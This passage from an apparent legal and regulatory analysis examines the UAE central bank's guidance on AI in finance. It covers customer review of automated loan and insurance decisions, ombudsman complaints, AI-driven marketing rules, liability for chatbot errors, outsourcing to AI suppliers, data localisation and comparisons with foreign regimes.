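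However, Section 7(c) implies that firms will make some decisions by AI alone, since it covers the review of AI-generated decisions. The middle model also allows AI to act first as long as someone is watching. An automated refusal of a small, standard loan therefore seems compatible with the note if an employee monitors refusals as they happen, can reverse them, and reviews any that a customer disputes. This approach would be much riskier for mortgages. The central bank could settle the matter with one worked example.

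A bank that relies on customers to ask for reviews will also miss most of its mistakes. Suppose the model refuses 800 applications a week, including 80 from people who would have repaid. If 5% of refused applicants ask for a review, and those wrongly refused are no more likely to ask than the rest, a person will review 40 cases, including only four of the 80 mistakes.

At 40 applications per officer per week, those reviews would take one officer. Having people decide all 800 refusals would take 20. The bank could instead send officers the 200 refusals closest to the cut-off, where the model's predictions are least certain. That would take five officers, and if half the mistakes were in that group, 40 wrongly refused applicants would get a review without asking. Leaving approvals to the model is easier to justify because those customers get what they asked for. However, a loan that someone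 can't afford also does harm.

### From a refused loan to the ombudsman

Suppose Layla, a nurse in Sharjah, applies to her bank for an AED 80,000 car loan. The bank's AI model rejects the application because it still counts a credit card she closed last year.

| Step | Time limit | Does it bind the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| She asks for the reason | — | Yes, under the Consumer Protection Standards |
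| She asks for a person to review the refusal | — | No, the central bank only recommends it |
| She makes a formal complaint | The bank acknowledges it in 2 business days and answers in 30 | Yes |
| She goes to Sanadak, the ombudsman | From 15 calendar days after her complaint | Yes, unless one side appeals in time |
| Either side appeals to Sanadak's committee | Within 30 business days | Yes, and the bank can't challenge the result if the dispute is worth AED 100,000 or less |

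The bank tells Layla that her existing debts are too high. She sends a letter proving that the card is closed and asks for a person to review the decision. A sensible bank would agree, because the check takes five minutes and the bank might gain a good customer. If the bank refuses or doesn't reply, she can make a formal complaint.

According to Axxion, the central bank refers firms to Article 8 of the Consumer Protection Regulation for complaints. The matching article of the Standards, CBUAE's *Article 8* (2021), sets the time limits, including one of thirty business days (about six weeks), though the central bank can prescribe a different limit. A bank's final answer must accept or reject the complaint and give detailed reasons, except for reasons that relate to financial crime.

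By complaining, Layla gets much of what the AI guidance only recommends. The bank's complaints team must be independent of the managers who run its retail business, and able to review the case itself and propose redress. The rules don't require anyone to reassess the loan application, but the bank would have trouble presenting a chatbot's answer as an independent review.

A complaint can also help other customers. The CBUAE requires firms to look for the root cause, which may be a fault in a system, and to correct it promptly. If 50 customers complain about closed cards, the bank has to repair the data feed as well as the 50 files. An informal review might fix Layla's application without repairing the feed.

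She doesn't have to wait the full six weeks before going to Sanadak. The current wait appears to be 15 calendar days from the complaint to the bank, which is the period given in Sanadak's *Annual Report* for 2025, in its screening questions for people about to file, and by Arabian Business. Sanadak's answers to common questions still give 30 calendar days, and CBUAE's *Establishment of an Ombudsman Unit for The United Arab Emirates Regulation* (2023) gives 30 business days. Arabian Business also reports that Sanadak's own handling time was cut from 30 working days to 15.

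The bigger problem is that Sanadak might not take the case. According to the annual report, it excludes complaints about a firm's "internal policies or decisions", including risk management and pricing, and the bank would argue that deciding whom to lend to is risk management. The 2023 regulation is less absolute. It says Sanadak "can" reject a complaint that materially concerns risk management, and may leave questions of legitimate commercial judgement to the courts.

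Sanadak does accept complaints that a firm refused a product because of the customer's gender, family or socio-economic status, or membership of a minority group. It can uphold a complaint if the firm broke central bank rules, relied on an irrelevant consideration or gave no satisfactory explanation. Layla should therefore complain that the bank counted a debt that doesn't exist and wouldn't explain its decision, because Sanadak can much more easily dismiss a complaint that the bank ought to have lent her the money. Even if she wins, she is more likely to get a corrected file and a fresh decision than an order to lend.

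An insurance customer is in a stronger position, because the policy is a contract that Sanadak can read. In one case in the annual report, an insurer rejected a claim for a car submerged in rainwater, although the customer's comprehensive policy covered it. Sanadak reviewed the policy and took up the claim with the insurer, and the cover was restored. The outcome should be the same if an AI system rejects such a claim.

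Sanadak handled 33,742 complaints in 2025. It resolved 27,795 complaints and appeals, and customers won 45% of those. The remaining cases were still open at the end of the year or had been dropped. The figures don't show refused loans or decisions made with AI separately, so they are a poor guide to Layla's chances.

The first complaint is free, but an appeal costs AED 500, which Sanadak refunds if the appellant wins. Sanadak's *Resolution process* gives either side 30 business days to appeal a decision and 14 business days to report what they have done to comply with it. Article 148 of the central bank law, published on the government portal UAE Legislation as *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Regarding the Central Bank* (2025), sends appeals to a committee with at least two judges and one expert. The committee first proposes a settlement and issues a decision if that fails. If the dispute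 is worth more than AED 100,000, either side then has 30 days to take it to the Court of Appeal.

It isn't obvious how to value a refused loan. Layla asked for AED 80,000, but her loss may be only the AED 3,000 in extra interest she pays another lender. Both figures are below the limit. For someone refused a mortgage of AED 1.5 million, the choice between using the loan amount and using the loss could decide whether the bank can challenge the result.

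Layla could also skip Sanadak and sue the bank, but a customer with an insurance dispute has to go to Sanadak first. It is less clear whether customers of finance companies can use Sanadak. Article 148 gives it power over banks and insurers and lets the central bank add other firms, though Sanadak's website invites complaints against any licensed institution.

### What data protection law adds

Article 18 of the UAE's data protection law may give some customers a binding right to human review, which is firmer than anything in the AI note. It requires the organisation to involve a person in reviewing an automated decision when the customer asks, and it also lets people object to automated decisions that seriously affect them.

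Layla probably can't use it, because the law excludes banking and credit data, but an insurance customer might be able to. Organisations have six months to comply after the government issues the law's executive regulations, which it had not done by mid-2025.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies, whereas in the UAE the customer has to object. The EU's exceptions resemble the UAE's but are tighter. An EU lender can rely on a contract only if the automated decision is necessary for the contract, while in the UAE the contract's terms only have to include automated processing. Consent in the EU has to be explicit. Even when a contract or consent allows the decision, the EU customer can still have a person intervene, give her side and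 contest the result.

EU law also makes it harder for a firm to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A UAE firm can more easily argue that an employee's approval took the decision outside Article 18.

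The central bank's recommendation is broader than either law in one respect, because it doesn't require a decision to have serious effects. The customer whose cashback claim was rejected can therefore use it, but only to request a human review.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some AI errors, but they also tend to defer to the machine's answer, which researchers call automation bias. The most relevant experiment is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. It asked 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending and hiring decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a discriminatory system and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so having a person decide did not prevent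 the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Training doesn't fully prevent people from following wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had taken 20 hours of training in how to use AI and could ignore its advice. Half saw correct advice throughout and scored 85% on average. The others saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and averaged 73%.

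Experience helps more. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time, so even they misjudged over half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion.

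A bank's reviewers may do better than the people in all three experiments, who saw the AI's answer while making an initial decision and had no reason to suspect that particular case. A reviewer who opens Layla's file knows that she disputes the refusal and has a letter from her that the model wasn't given. The results are more worrying where officers approve a model's recommendations all day, even though that arrangement sounds the safest of those on the central bank's list.

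### What a useful review needs

The reviewer has to be able to change the decision. If an employee can confirm a refusal with one click but needs the head of credit's approval to overturn it, most refusals will stand, whatever the files contain. Requiring a short written reason for either outcome would remove some of the pressure to confirm refusals. Under the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, human involvement likewise counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

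A reviewer who sees only a score of 20 and the words "high debt" can do little except agree. A SHAP breakdown would show how much the debt lowered Layla's score, but not that the debt no longer exists. To establish that, the reviewer needs her letter, the original credit report and enough time to call the other bank. Reading the documents and forming a view before seeing the score would also help, since people find it harder to disagree with an answer they have already read.

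A bank can't judge its reviewers only by how often they overturn the model, because a rate of 2% could mean that the model is very good or that nobody is really checking. To test this, the bank can add 20 old applications that it knows the model wrongly refused to the reviewers' cases. The low rate is reassuring if reviewers correct 17 of them, but if they correct only four, customers who ask for a human review are mostly waiting several days for the same answer the model gave.

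## What does the guidance say about marketing and selling with AI?

In Section 7(d) of the note, the central bank recommends that firms not use AI to pressure customers into buying, to target them with unsuitable products or to mislead them. The note doesn't ban any of this, but binding rules already prohibit most of it.

Axxion writes that AI "must not be used for pressure-selling, unsuitable targeting, or misleading marketing", which overstates the note, as did the "cannot" in Gulf News. The Consumer Protection Standards, not the note, prohibit banks from using a chatbot to badger customers.

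### AI that markets, and marketing about AI

"Misleading AI marketing" could mean misleading marketing that AI produces or targets, or false claims about a firm's AI. The recommendation appears to cover only the first, because it concerns what firms use AI to do. On this reading, it would apply if a bank published an advertisement with a savings rate that a language model had invented, but not if an employee wrote that "our AI finds you the lowest rate" when the bank has no such system, because the bank would be misleading customers without using AI.

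The Consumer Protection Regulation bans deceptive advertising. The CBUAE defines advertising to include information about a firm as well as its products, so the ban extends to claims about the firm's AI. Firms also must not exaggerate a product's advantages. A lender that advertised "unbiased AI decisions" without testing its model for bias would have trouble defending the claim.

### The binding rules on selling

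CBUAE's *Article 5* (2021), the part of the Standards on business conduct, forbids firms to put undue pressure on consumers, which the Regulation defines as any practice that could reasonably be considered "excessive or persistent in the circumstances". Misleading conduct includes leaving out important facts, exploiting a customer's lack of knowledge and inventing a deadline to get a quick decision. A language model could easily break the rule against invented deadlines. If messages that say "offer ends tonight" get more replies, a system that learns from replies may start to write them about offers that don't end tonight.

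Clause 5.1.1.17 is the most important rule for AI because it limits whom a firm approaches as well as what it tells them. If a product doesn't suit a group of consumers, the firm must not target that group.

The rules on advice are harder to apply to AI. A chatbot that states a card's interest rate only gives information. If a customer asks which card to choose and the chatbot recommends one, its answer probably counts as "Specific Advice", which covers a recommendation by any method of communication that seems intended to influence the customer's choice. The CBUAE Standards require the bank to document such advice and to give the customer a copy if she buys the product. They also require staff who give it to be qualified, but they define "staff" as employees and third parties acting for the bank, and it's unclear whether a chatbot is either.

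### What the telemarketing rules add

The central bank introduced the binding Telemarketing Regulation eight days after the note. According to CMS's *New telemarketing rules* (2026), it covers sales messages sent by text, email, chat box, website, social media or app, as well as telephone calls. Firms had until 29 June 2026 to comply. Telemarketers must not make false or misleading claims or apply unjustified pressure. The regulation also binds insurers, which the Consumer Protection Regulation, read literally, does not.

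Its authors plainly expected firms to use AI, but they wrote several of the rules with human callers in mind.

| Rule | How well it fits an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Customers must agree to contact in advance and choose between a person, a robocall and an AI agent | Well, because it names AI agents |
| Firms may call only between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., and may contact a customer at most once a day and twice a week | Well, because a program can follow the limits exactly |
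| Firms must not contact someone who didn't answer an earlier attempt | Well, if the firm stops its dialler from trying again |
| Telemarketers need a standard script that is accurate and emphasises risks | Well for a recorded message, badly for a language model that writes its own sentences |
| Telemarketers need at least 15 hours of training before they start | Badly, because a program has no obvious equivalent |

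The ban on pressure probably applies to AI agents, since it would be odd to require customers' consent to AI agents without restricting what those agents say. A bank might still argue that an AI agent isn't a "telemarketer". CMS reports that firms' logs must identify "the telemarketer (or automated system)", which gives that argument some support because it lists the two separately.

The UAE Cabinet's older telemarketing rules, *Cabinet Resolution No. (56) of 2024 Concerning the Telemarketing Regulations* (2024), also cover other sectors. They forbid deception and unjustified pressure in marketing calls, texts and social media messages. They apply to companies in financial free zones, so a DIFC firm that falls outside the AI note must still obey them. The maximum fine is AED 150,000, according to *UAE's new telemarketing regulations come into force* (Hamamsah, 2024).

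### An honest loan offer to the wrong customer

In the earlier example of a mis-sold credit card, the message left out the interest rate. Targeting can be a problem even when the message is accurate.

Suppose a bank's model finds customers whose balance has fallen below AED 200 and offers them a loan of AED 3,000 through the app. The offer states the AED 100 fee, the 3% monthly interest and all the required warnings. Omar gets it because his salary is three days late. He repays the loan after a month, having paid AED 190 in fees and interest. Sara gets it because her rent takes most of her pay. She can afford only the interest, so after a year she has paid AED 1,180 and still owes AED 3,000.

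The note recommends not targeting customers with unsuitable products. The loan may suit Omar but not Sara, so to follow the advice the bank has to tell them apart before it sends the message. It can do so from its own data, which show that Omar's account has run low once and Sara's runs low every month.

Clause 5.1.1.17 turns this advice into a duty. The clause refers to "groups", and customers who run out of money every month are a group even if the bank hasn't named them, so the bank would have a weak defence if it said that its model picks individuals. The bank must also check that Sara can afford the loan before it lends, and a proper check should lead to a refusal. But the targeting rule applies when the bank sends the offer, so the bank could break it without lending her anything.

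The cause may be what the bank trained the model to predict. A model trained to predict who will accept a loan will rank Sara first, because she needs money every month. Omar will rank first if the model is trained to predict who will accept, repay on time and not need to borrow again. The CBUAE requires firms to document any profiling of consumers for sales and keep the record for at least five years, so an examiner could ask which prediction the bank had chosen.

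One message puts little pressure on a customer. The Telemarketing Regulation allows at most two a week, or 104 a year. A court or supervisor could still find that "persistent" for someone in Sara's position, so staying within the limit doesn't guarantee that a campaign is acceptable.

If an AI agent telephoned Sara instead, the bank might breach Clause 5.1.1.10 of the Standards, which prohibits marketing loans to individuals by telephone. That ban may still apply even though the later Telemarketing Regulation allows marketing calls with consent. The Regulation prevails over earlier rules where they conflict, but there may be no conflict here, because a bank can obey both by not phoning people about loans. Until the central bank clarifies this, it would be safer for the bank not to make the call.

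The bank is responsible for the offer even if no employee chose Sara to receive it. Its board must approve telemarketing in writing, and its senior managers must watch for signs of abusive selling, including "abnormal sales variance". A sudden rise in loans to people with empty accounts is one such sign, and a manager who missed it couldn't put all the blame on the data scientists.

### A chatbot that gets a fee wrong

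Mariam asks her bank's chatbot whether a credit card has an annual fee, and the chatbot answers no. The card costs AED 300 a year. The fee is listed in both the bank's price list and the summary of key facts, which she signs without reading closely.

The note's advice against misleading customers fits this case only loosely, since the bank didn't set out to mislead anyone. Clause 2.1.1.23 of the CBUAE Standards, which is binding, applies more clearly. It doesn't mention intent, and it requires all of a firm's communications to consumers, including those from a chatbot, to be accurate before, during and after the sale.

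The signed summary is the bank's best defence against a refund claim. The bank could argue that Mariam owed the fee under her contract and that only the chatbot's answer was wrong. But the CBUAE defines an "error" as an outcome contrary to "an agreement, understanding or documented policy" that affects a consumer. Mariam understood from the bank that the card was free, and might have chosen another if she had known the price. I think she has the better case, though it depends on a broad reading of "understanding".

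British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a similar dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him that he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why the passenger should have checked one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

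The ruling doesn't bind anyone in the UAE, and Mariam, unlike the passenger, signed a correct statement of the fee. But she can cite a specific rule requiring her bank's communications to be accurate, while he had to rely on the general law of negligence.

If the chatbot gave 600 customers the same answer and each paid the fee once, they have paid AED 180,000 in total. Once a bank identifies an error, the CBUAE requires it to correct the error for all affected consumers, not just those who complain, and to write to them within ten business days. The bank must also return, without waiting for a claim, any money it gained from the error, and report a system-wide error to the central bank immediately.

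To find the 600, the bank needs a record of what its chatbot told each customer. It may have to search carefully, because a language model can give the right fee when asked in English and the wrong one when asked in Arabic. Preventing the error is easier. The bank can have the chatbot copy fees from the current price list instead of composing an answer, and transfer the customer to an employee if the fee isn't listed.

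### Why a private message is harder to police

A published advertisement is the same for everyone, so a supervisor, a competitor or a journalist can check its claims. A personalised offer may have 50,000 versions, each seen by one customer. Sara doesn't know that Omar received the same offer, or that customers with more savings received a cheaper one, so she can't compare the offers and complain.

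Some of the advertising rules may also not apply to private messages. The CBUAE defines advertising as information for "public display", and a message in one person's app doesn't fit that description well. But the definition also includes promotions aimed at existing customers, and the rules expressly cover mobile applications. The separate ban on misleading marketing and sales conduct doesn't depend on public display.

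Checking a sample of messages helps less than a bank might expect. Suppose 1% of the 50,000 messages, or 500, contain a false deadline. An employee who reads 100 at random has a 37% chance of seeing none of them. Reading 300 reduces that to about 5%. An employee who reads only English will find none if they are all in the Urdu messages.

A bank can largely solve this by having employees approve, say, 20 messages and letting the model choose among them. That would also fit the Telemarketing Regulation's rule on scripts. But approving messages wouldn't prevent the accurate loan offer to Sara, which is unfair because of who receives it and when, and neither appears in the text.

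The records firms must keep don't fully solve this either. According to CMS, telemarketing logs must include at least the time, customer's name and purpose of each communication. These details would show how often a bank contacted Sara, but not what its AI agent told her or why the model selected her. A bank that wants to check its own selling should also keep the full text of each communication and the data that triggered each offer.

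Mystery shopping, which the Standards require, has a similar weakness. An employee posing as a customer can test how a chatbot answers questions about fees, but she will never receive the offer that went to Sara if her test account always has plenty of money in it. To test for such offers, the bank would need accounts that run out of money every month.

The bank could also look at what happens to the people its model selects. Say it offers the loan to 1,000 eligible customers chosen at random and 1,000 chosen by the model, and the same number in each group accept. If 4% of borrowers in the random group fall behind on repayments and 12% in the model's group do, the model is selecting people whom the loan is likely to hurt.

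## Who answers for AI supplied by another company?

Under Section 9 of the guidance note, a licensed institution remains responsible for the AI functions it outsources, so a bank can't answer a complaint about its chatbot by blaming the company that built it.

Binding rules already contain this principle, so it doesn't depend on the guidance note. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Outsourcing Regulation for Banks* (2021) makes banks "fully responsible" for the risks of anything they outsource. Rasheed reports that the same principle appears in the new Operational Risk Management Regulation, which also covers insurers and payment firms.

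The rules for banks define outsourcing as an agreement for another party to perform, on a continuing basis, an activity that the bank does or could do itself. A supplier-run chatbot that answers customers every day fits this definition. A model that the bank buys once and runs on its own servers fits less well, though the note's advice on other companies' models still applies.

A bank needs the central bank's non-objection before it outsources any material activity, and the central bank generally won't let it outsource the management of risk-taking functions such as credit. A bank should be able to buy a credit score and apply its own lending policy to it, but it probably couldn't let a supplier's system approve and refuse loans by the supplier's criteria.

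### What Section 9 recommends

The table gives the recommendations in Section 9 as Axxion reports them. Some have a binding rule behind them.

| Recommendation | Strength in the note | Nearest binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Check a supplier's reputation, governance, security and data protection | "Should" | All licensed institutions must assess the risks of third-party arrangements and carry out due diligence |
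| Obtain contractual rights to audit the supplier and get information from it | "Should" | Banks' outsourcing contracts must give the central bank access to the supplier |
| Have an independent cybersecurity review of AI suppliers every year | "Should" | Banks must ensure that suppliers keep information secure, with no set interval for reviews |
| Hold outside models to the same standards as in-house ones | "Should" | The Model Management Standards, for banks |
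| Use a range of suppliers | Preferred "where feasible" | All licensed institutions need exit plans for arrangements that are material to critical operations |

Hadef & Partners' *AI in Banking & Finance in the UAE* (2026) says that firms are expected to include outside models in their inventories and be able to suspend those models.

The yearly cybersecurity review could be wasteful if every firm commissioned its own. A supplier with 40 bank customers would host 40 teams of testers a year, most of whom would find the same faults. One report from an outside auditor, shared with all 40 banks, would arguably count as independent as long as it covered the service they use. But a clean security report doesn't show whether the model gives good answers, so it can't replace each firm's own tests.

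Applying "the same standards" is the most demanding item. A bank tests its own credit model before deploying it, so it should do the same with a supplier's. It can set the same limit on wrong refusals for both models, but it can't always get the same evidence about them, because it may never learn what data the supplier used for training.

### How the duties reach an outside claims handler

Suppose a motor insurer pays another company to handle its claims. The claims handler uses a third company's model to assess damage from photographs. The model misclassifies new damage to Yusuf's car as an old dent, and the handler rejects his AED 9,000 claim on the insurer's behalf.

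If the handler has no central bank licence, the note is addressed to the insurer and not the handler, so the insurer has the duty to give Yusuf written reasons. To meet that duty, the insurer needs a contract that requires the handler to provide the photographs, the model's output and the reason for the rejection. The handler then needs similar terms from the company that made the model. Without them, the handler has promised the insurer something it can't deliver, and the insurer may only find out when Yusuf complains.

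Axxion, which is a claims handler of this kind, advises insurers to write several things into these contracts:

- rights to audit the handler and review its cybersecurity
- reports on bias tests, and documents that explain the model
- access to the off switch
- terms for ending the contract and returning the data

The list is sensible, although the bias reports and explanations serve other sections of the note more than Section 9. Axxion's claim that every supplier contract needs an addendum is too strong, because some contracts will already have these terms and some suppliers use no AI.

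The contract should also settle who bears the cost of a mistake. The insurer owes Yusuf his AED 9,000 under the policy, whoever was at fault. It may be able to recover the money from the handler afterwards, but Yusuf shouldn't have to wait while the two companies argue about it.

The central bank could regulate a supplier directly if the supplier itself needed a licence. CMS's *The new UAE Central Bank law* interprets the 2025 law as extending to technology companies that "facilitate financial services". Supplying software or infrastructure doesn't automatically require a licence, but according to Mondaq's *Function over form*, platforms that carry on a licensed activity do need one. The company that made the photograph model should therefore not need a licence, while a company whose app itself makes loans would. Hadef & Partners' *UAE Central Bank Law* (2026) lists the penalties for unlicensed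 business as imprisonment and fines of AED 50,000 to AED 500 million.

### Can a bank audit a large AI developer?

The developer of a general-purpose language model is the hardest supplier for a bank to oversee, and may be a foreign company far larger than the bank. Thomson Reuters points out that banks have to try to validate models they "didn't originally build and don't wholly control".

When a UAE bank outsources a service, the Central Bank of the UAE requires the contract to give the Central Bank and its agents access to the supplier, including site visits if the Central Bank considers them necessary. The supplier must also report breaches of the bank's data without undue delay. A bank that accepts a developer's standard online terms could therefore break a binding rule that is separate from the AI guidance.

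Compulsory terms can help a bank negotiate. Simmons & Simmons' *New Outsourcing Regulation for Banks Operating within the UAE* says such terms take some matters "off the negotiation table", since the bank can truthfully say it isn't allowed to sign without them. This works on a supplier that needs the business, but a large developer might refuse the terms. The bank might then do better to buy the same model through a cloud company that is used to dealing with financial regulators.

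The access clause is for the central bank, but the AI note recommends that the firm also have its own audit rights, which are harder to get. Solicitors Journal's *Contracting for AI in financial services outsourcing* compares the current negotiations to the early days of cloud contracts. AFME, a trade association for banks in Europe's financial markets, has asked suppliers to give adequate notice of new AI features, let customers switch them off, and disclose how they use customers' data, which suggests that suppliers don't already do all of this.

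Developers offer some evidence without an audit. The largest publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found, and they commonly share outside auditors' security reports with business customers. These documents help a bank judge the developer's general competence, but not whether the model can handle the bank's own tasks, such as quoting its overdraft fee in Arabic.

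| What the bank wants to know | Its best source |
|---|---|
| Does the chatbot give the right fees? | Its own tests |
| Does the system treat similar customers alike? | Its own tests |
| Is the developer's security good? | An outside auditor's report |
| Does the developer delete customers' messages when it says it does? | A contractual promise, and an auditor's report if one covers it |
| Did the training data include people like the bank's customers? | The developer, which may not answer |

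The bank can learn a lot from the first two rows. Suppose it asks the chatbot 300 questions about its products in English and the same 300 in Arabic. If it gets 3 wrong answers in English and 24 in Arabic, the bank can tell, without seeing the training data, that the Arabic service isn't ready.

The bank can't answer the fourth question by testing, because a deleted message and a secretly retained one look the same from outside, so it has to rely on the contract. FINOS's *Legal Contractual Agreements*, a checklist from a group that develops open-source software for finance, also suggests asking whether the supplier can provide information on its training data and what indemnity it offers. An indemnity could repay some of the bank's losses, but the bank would still be responsible to its customers.

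Contracts also need to fit the UAE's reporting deadlines. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons recommend requiring suppliers to notify customers of serious AI failures on a timetable that reflects the customer's own reporting duties. A UAE bank may have only four hours to tell the central bank, so a supplier's promise to notify it within 24 hours may not be enough.

### Keeping customers' data in the country

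Banks have to follow two separate rules on where data goes, and they can easily satisfy one while breaking the other. The first is the Central Bank of the UAE's requirement that a bank store its "Master System of Record", the data it needs for all its core activities, inside the UAE. A foreign bank's branch can instead keep a local copy, updated at least daily, if the central bank approves.

Under the second rule, a bank must not share a customer's confidential data outside the UAE without the central bank's approval and the customer's prior written consent. The customer must also acknowledge in writing that foreign legal proceedings could give others access to the data. If a bank's chatbot sends a question about a customer's mortgage to a model in Ireland, the bank has arguably shared that customer's data abroad, even though its master record never left the UAE.

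Insurers have more freedom because the Outsourcing Regulation covers only banks. But the storage rule now applies to insurers too. Pinsent Masons and Crowe report that the Operational Risk Management Regulation requires every licensed institution to keep its master record in the UAE. When sending data abroad, insurers mainly have to consider the general data protection law, where it applies to them, and the Consumer Protection Standards mentioned in the AI note.

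Axxion gives firms three ways to use commercial AI within these rules.

**Using a model hosted in the UAE** is the simplest answer, but the firm has to check what "hosted" covers. The model might run in Dubai while the supplier sends logs or backups abroad. This is easy to get wrong. Axxion, for example, lists both Microsoft's UAE data centres and Amazon's in Bahrain as ways to process data locally, although Bahrain is outside the UAE.

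A bank could **remove the identifying details** by replacing Huda's name and account number with "Customer 4821" and keeping the key to itself. That may not be enough, because the Outsourcing Regulation treats data as confidential if the recipient could identify the customer by combining it with other information it has or is likely to get. If Huda writes that she is the only heart surgeon at a named hospital in Fujairah, the recipient could probably identify her without her name. The method suits tables of figures better than customers' messages.

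Axxion suggests using standard contractual clauses or explicit consent to transfer data lawfully under the data protection law. For a bank's confidential data, contractual clauses alone aren't enough, because the bank also needs the central bank's approval and the customer's written consent. Relying on consent is awkward when a bank has many customers. If 70% of 400,000 customers sign, the bank needs another system for the remaining 120,000, and it may find it simpler to use that system for everyone.

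A local cloud for finance may eventually make the first route easier. In February 2026 the central bank signed an agreement with Core42, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, to build one for licensed institutions. Zawya's *UAE central bank teams up with G42 unit on cloud services infrastructure* described a plan to launch a secure, isolated platform, while Pinsent Masons' *Sovereign financial cloud launch prompts UAE firms to rethink cloud and data* described the platform as already "launched". The agreement alone doesn't show that the platform is running, and a bank would also need to know which AI models it will offer before planning around it.

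Keeping everything in one country carries a risk that became obvious after conflict broke out in the region in February 2026. A bank with two data centres in the UAE can survive a fire in one of them, but a war or a national power failure could affect both, and an AI system that can run only on local servers has the same weakness. Unlock Blockchain, a news site on digital assets, cited unnamed banking executives in reporting that the central bank was letting banks apply, case by case, to host backup systems abroad, though it had not changed its general policy.

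### When many firms depend on one supplier

Concentration risk is the danger that one supplier's failure will hurt many firms at once. Careful checks by each firm can't remove this risk and may increase it. If ten banks investigate the market thoroughly and conclude that the same supplier is best, all ten will choose it.

Suppose ten banks rely on outside suppliers, and each supplier's service fails on one day in 1,000. If the banks use ten unrelated suppliers, two or more banks will lose service on the same day about once in 61 years. If they all share one supplier, all ten will lose service together about once every three years, and customers won't be able to switch to a card from another of these banks. A bank's own risk report will look the same in both cases, because its own risk doesn't depend on which supplier its competitors use.

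Shared mistakes are harder to notice than shared outages. If ten lenders use the same model and it underrates freelancers, a freelancer refused by one lender is likely to be refused by the other nine. If all ten refuse her, she may reasonably conclude that she is a bad risk, and no lender will see her repay a loan and learn that the model was wrong.

Buying from two suppliers helps only if they are independent of each other. A bank's chatbot and its claims software may come from different companies but use the same language model or run in the same data centre. Crowe notes that mapping everything a critical operation depends on can reveal these shared dependencies. The bank should also test its backup with realistic traffic. If the other nine banks have chosen the same backup, it could fail when they all switch to it at once.

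Measuring how many firms depend on the same AI developer requires information from all of them. The central bank is well placed to collect it, because banks must keep a register of their outsourcing and provide it on request. But banks only have to record details of the immediate supplier in the register, and don't have to record whose model that supplier uses. Ten registers could list ten different chatbot companies that all depend on one developer. The central bank can ask for more detail, but it would need to ask every bank the same question to get a useful answer.

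International bodies have reached a similar view. In an October 2025 report, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, used dependence on a few AI suppliers as a case study. It found that many authorities were at an early stage in monitoring AI risks. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervision, has also issued principles on managing third-party risk, according to Waystone's *WCS ME Regulatory Update December* (2026).

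The central bank can order a bank to end an outsourcing arrangement that poses undue risk to the financial system. This would be difficult if most banks used the same supplier, because they would all need a replacement at once. Acting while only three of the ten banks depended on the supplier would be much easier.

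## How does the guidance compare with rules elsewhere?

The UAE guidance is closest to Singapore's, which also sets out what the supervisor expects of financial firms without making it law. Qatar's central bank goes further and requires firms to get its approval before launching certain AI systems. The EU's AI Act and the data protection rules of the DIFC, Dubai's financial free zone, are binding law, but the EU's duties for credit models don't start until December 2027.

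| | UAE note | Qatar | Singapore | EU AI Act | DIFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Not binding alone | A guideline written as requirements | Supervisory expectations | Law | Law |
| Approval before use | None | From the central bank | None | None for credit models, which developers assess themselves | Certification for high-risk uses |
| Testing | Bias tests yearly and after changes | Risk and impact assessments | Tests in proportion to risk | Tests before release, and monitoring after it | Audits for high-risk uses |
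| Human review or explanation | Customers should be able to ask | Human oversight | Human oversight | A right to an explanation | A right to object to fully automated decisions, with exceptions |
| Suppliers | The firm stays responsible | Extra controls on high-risk purchases | The firm stays accountable | Developers have duties of their own | Covers companies that operate AI for others |
| Start | 11 February 2026 | 4 September 2024 | 7 October 2027, with some parts a year later | 2 December 2027 | 1 September 2023 |
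| Penalty | None for the note alone | The central bank's general powers | None for the guidelines alone | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Fines, and compensation through the courts |

### Which systems get the strictest treatment?

The UAE note singles out decisions that affect a customer's access to financial services, while Qatar's guideline focuses on the effect on the firm. According to a Library of Congress summary (2024), the Qatari guideline treats a system as high-risk if it could have a "significant negative impact to an entity's operations or financial system".

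Suppose a credit model wrongly refuses 300 nurses a year at a bank with 200,000 borrowers. These are high-impact decisions in the UAE because they matter a great deal to the nurses. The refusals barely affect the bank, so their effect on it might not make the model high-risk in Qatar. If the same model approved thousands of loans that customers couldn't repay, it would be high-risk in Qatar too.

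Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists the systems that count as high-risk. They include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A listed system counts as high-risk even if the lender can show that it has never harmed anyone. The Act exempts systems that only do a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile people, which credit scoring nearly always does. The list also excludes AI that detects financial fraud and models that score companies.

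The EU's list of high-risk uses leaves out much of insurance, including the pricing of motor insurance and all insurance claims. Software that rejects a motor claim is therefore outside the high-risk category, though it is a central case for the UAE guidance.

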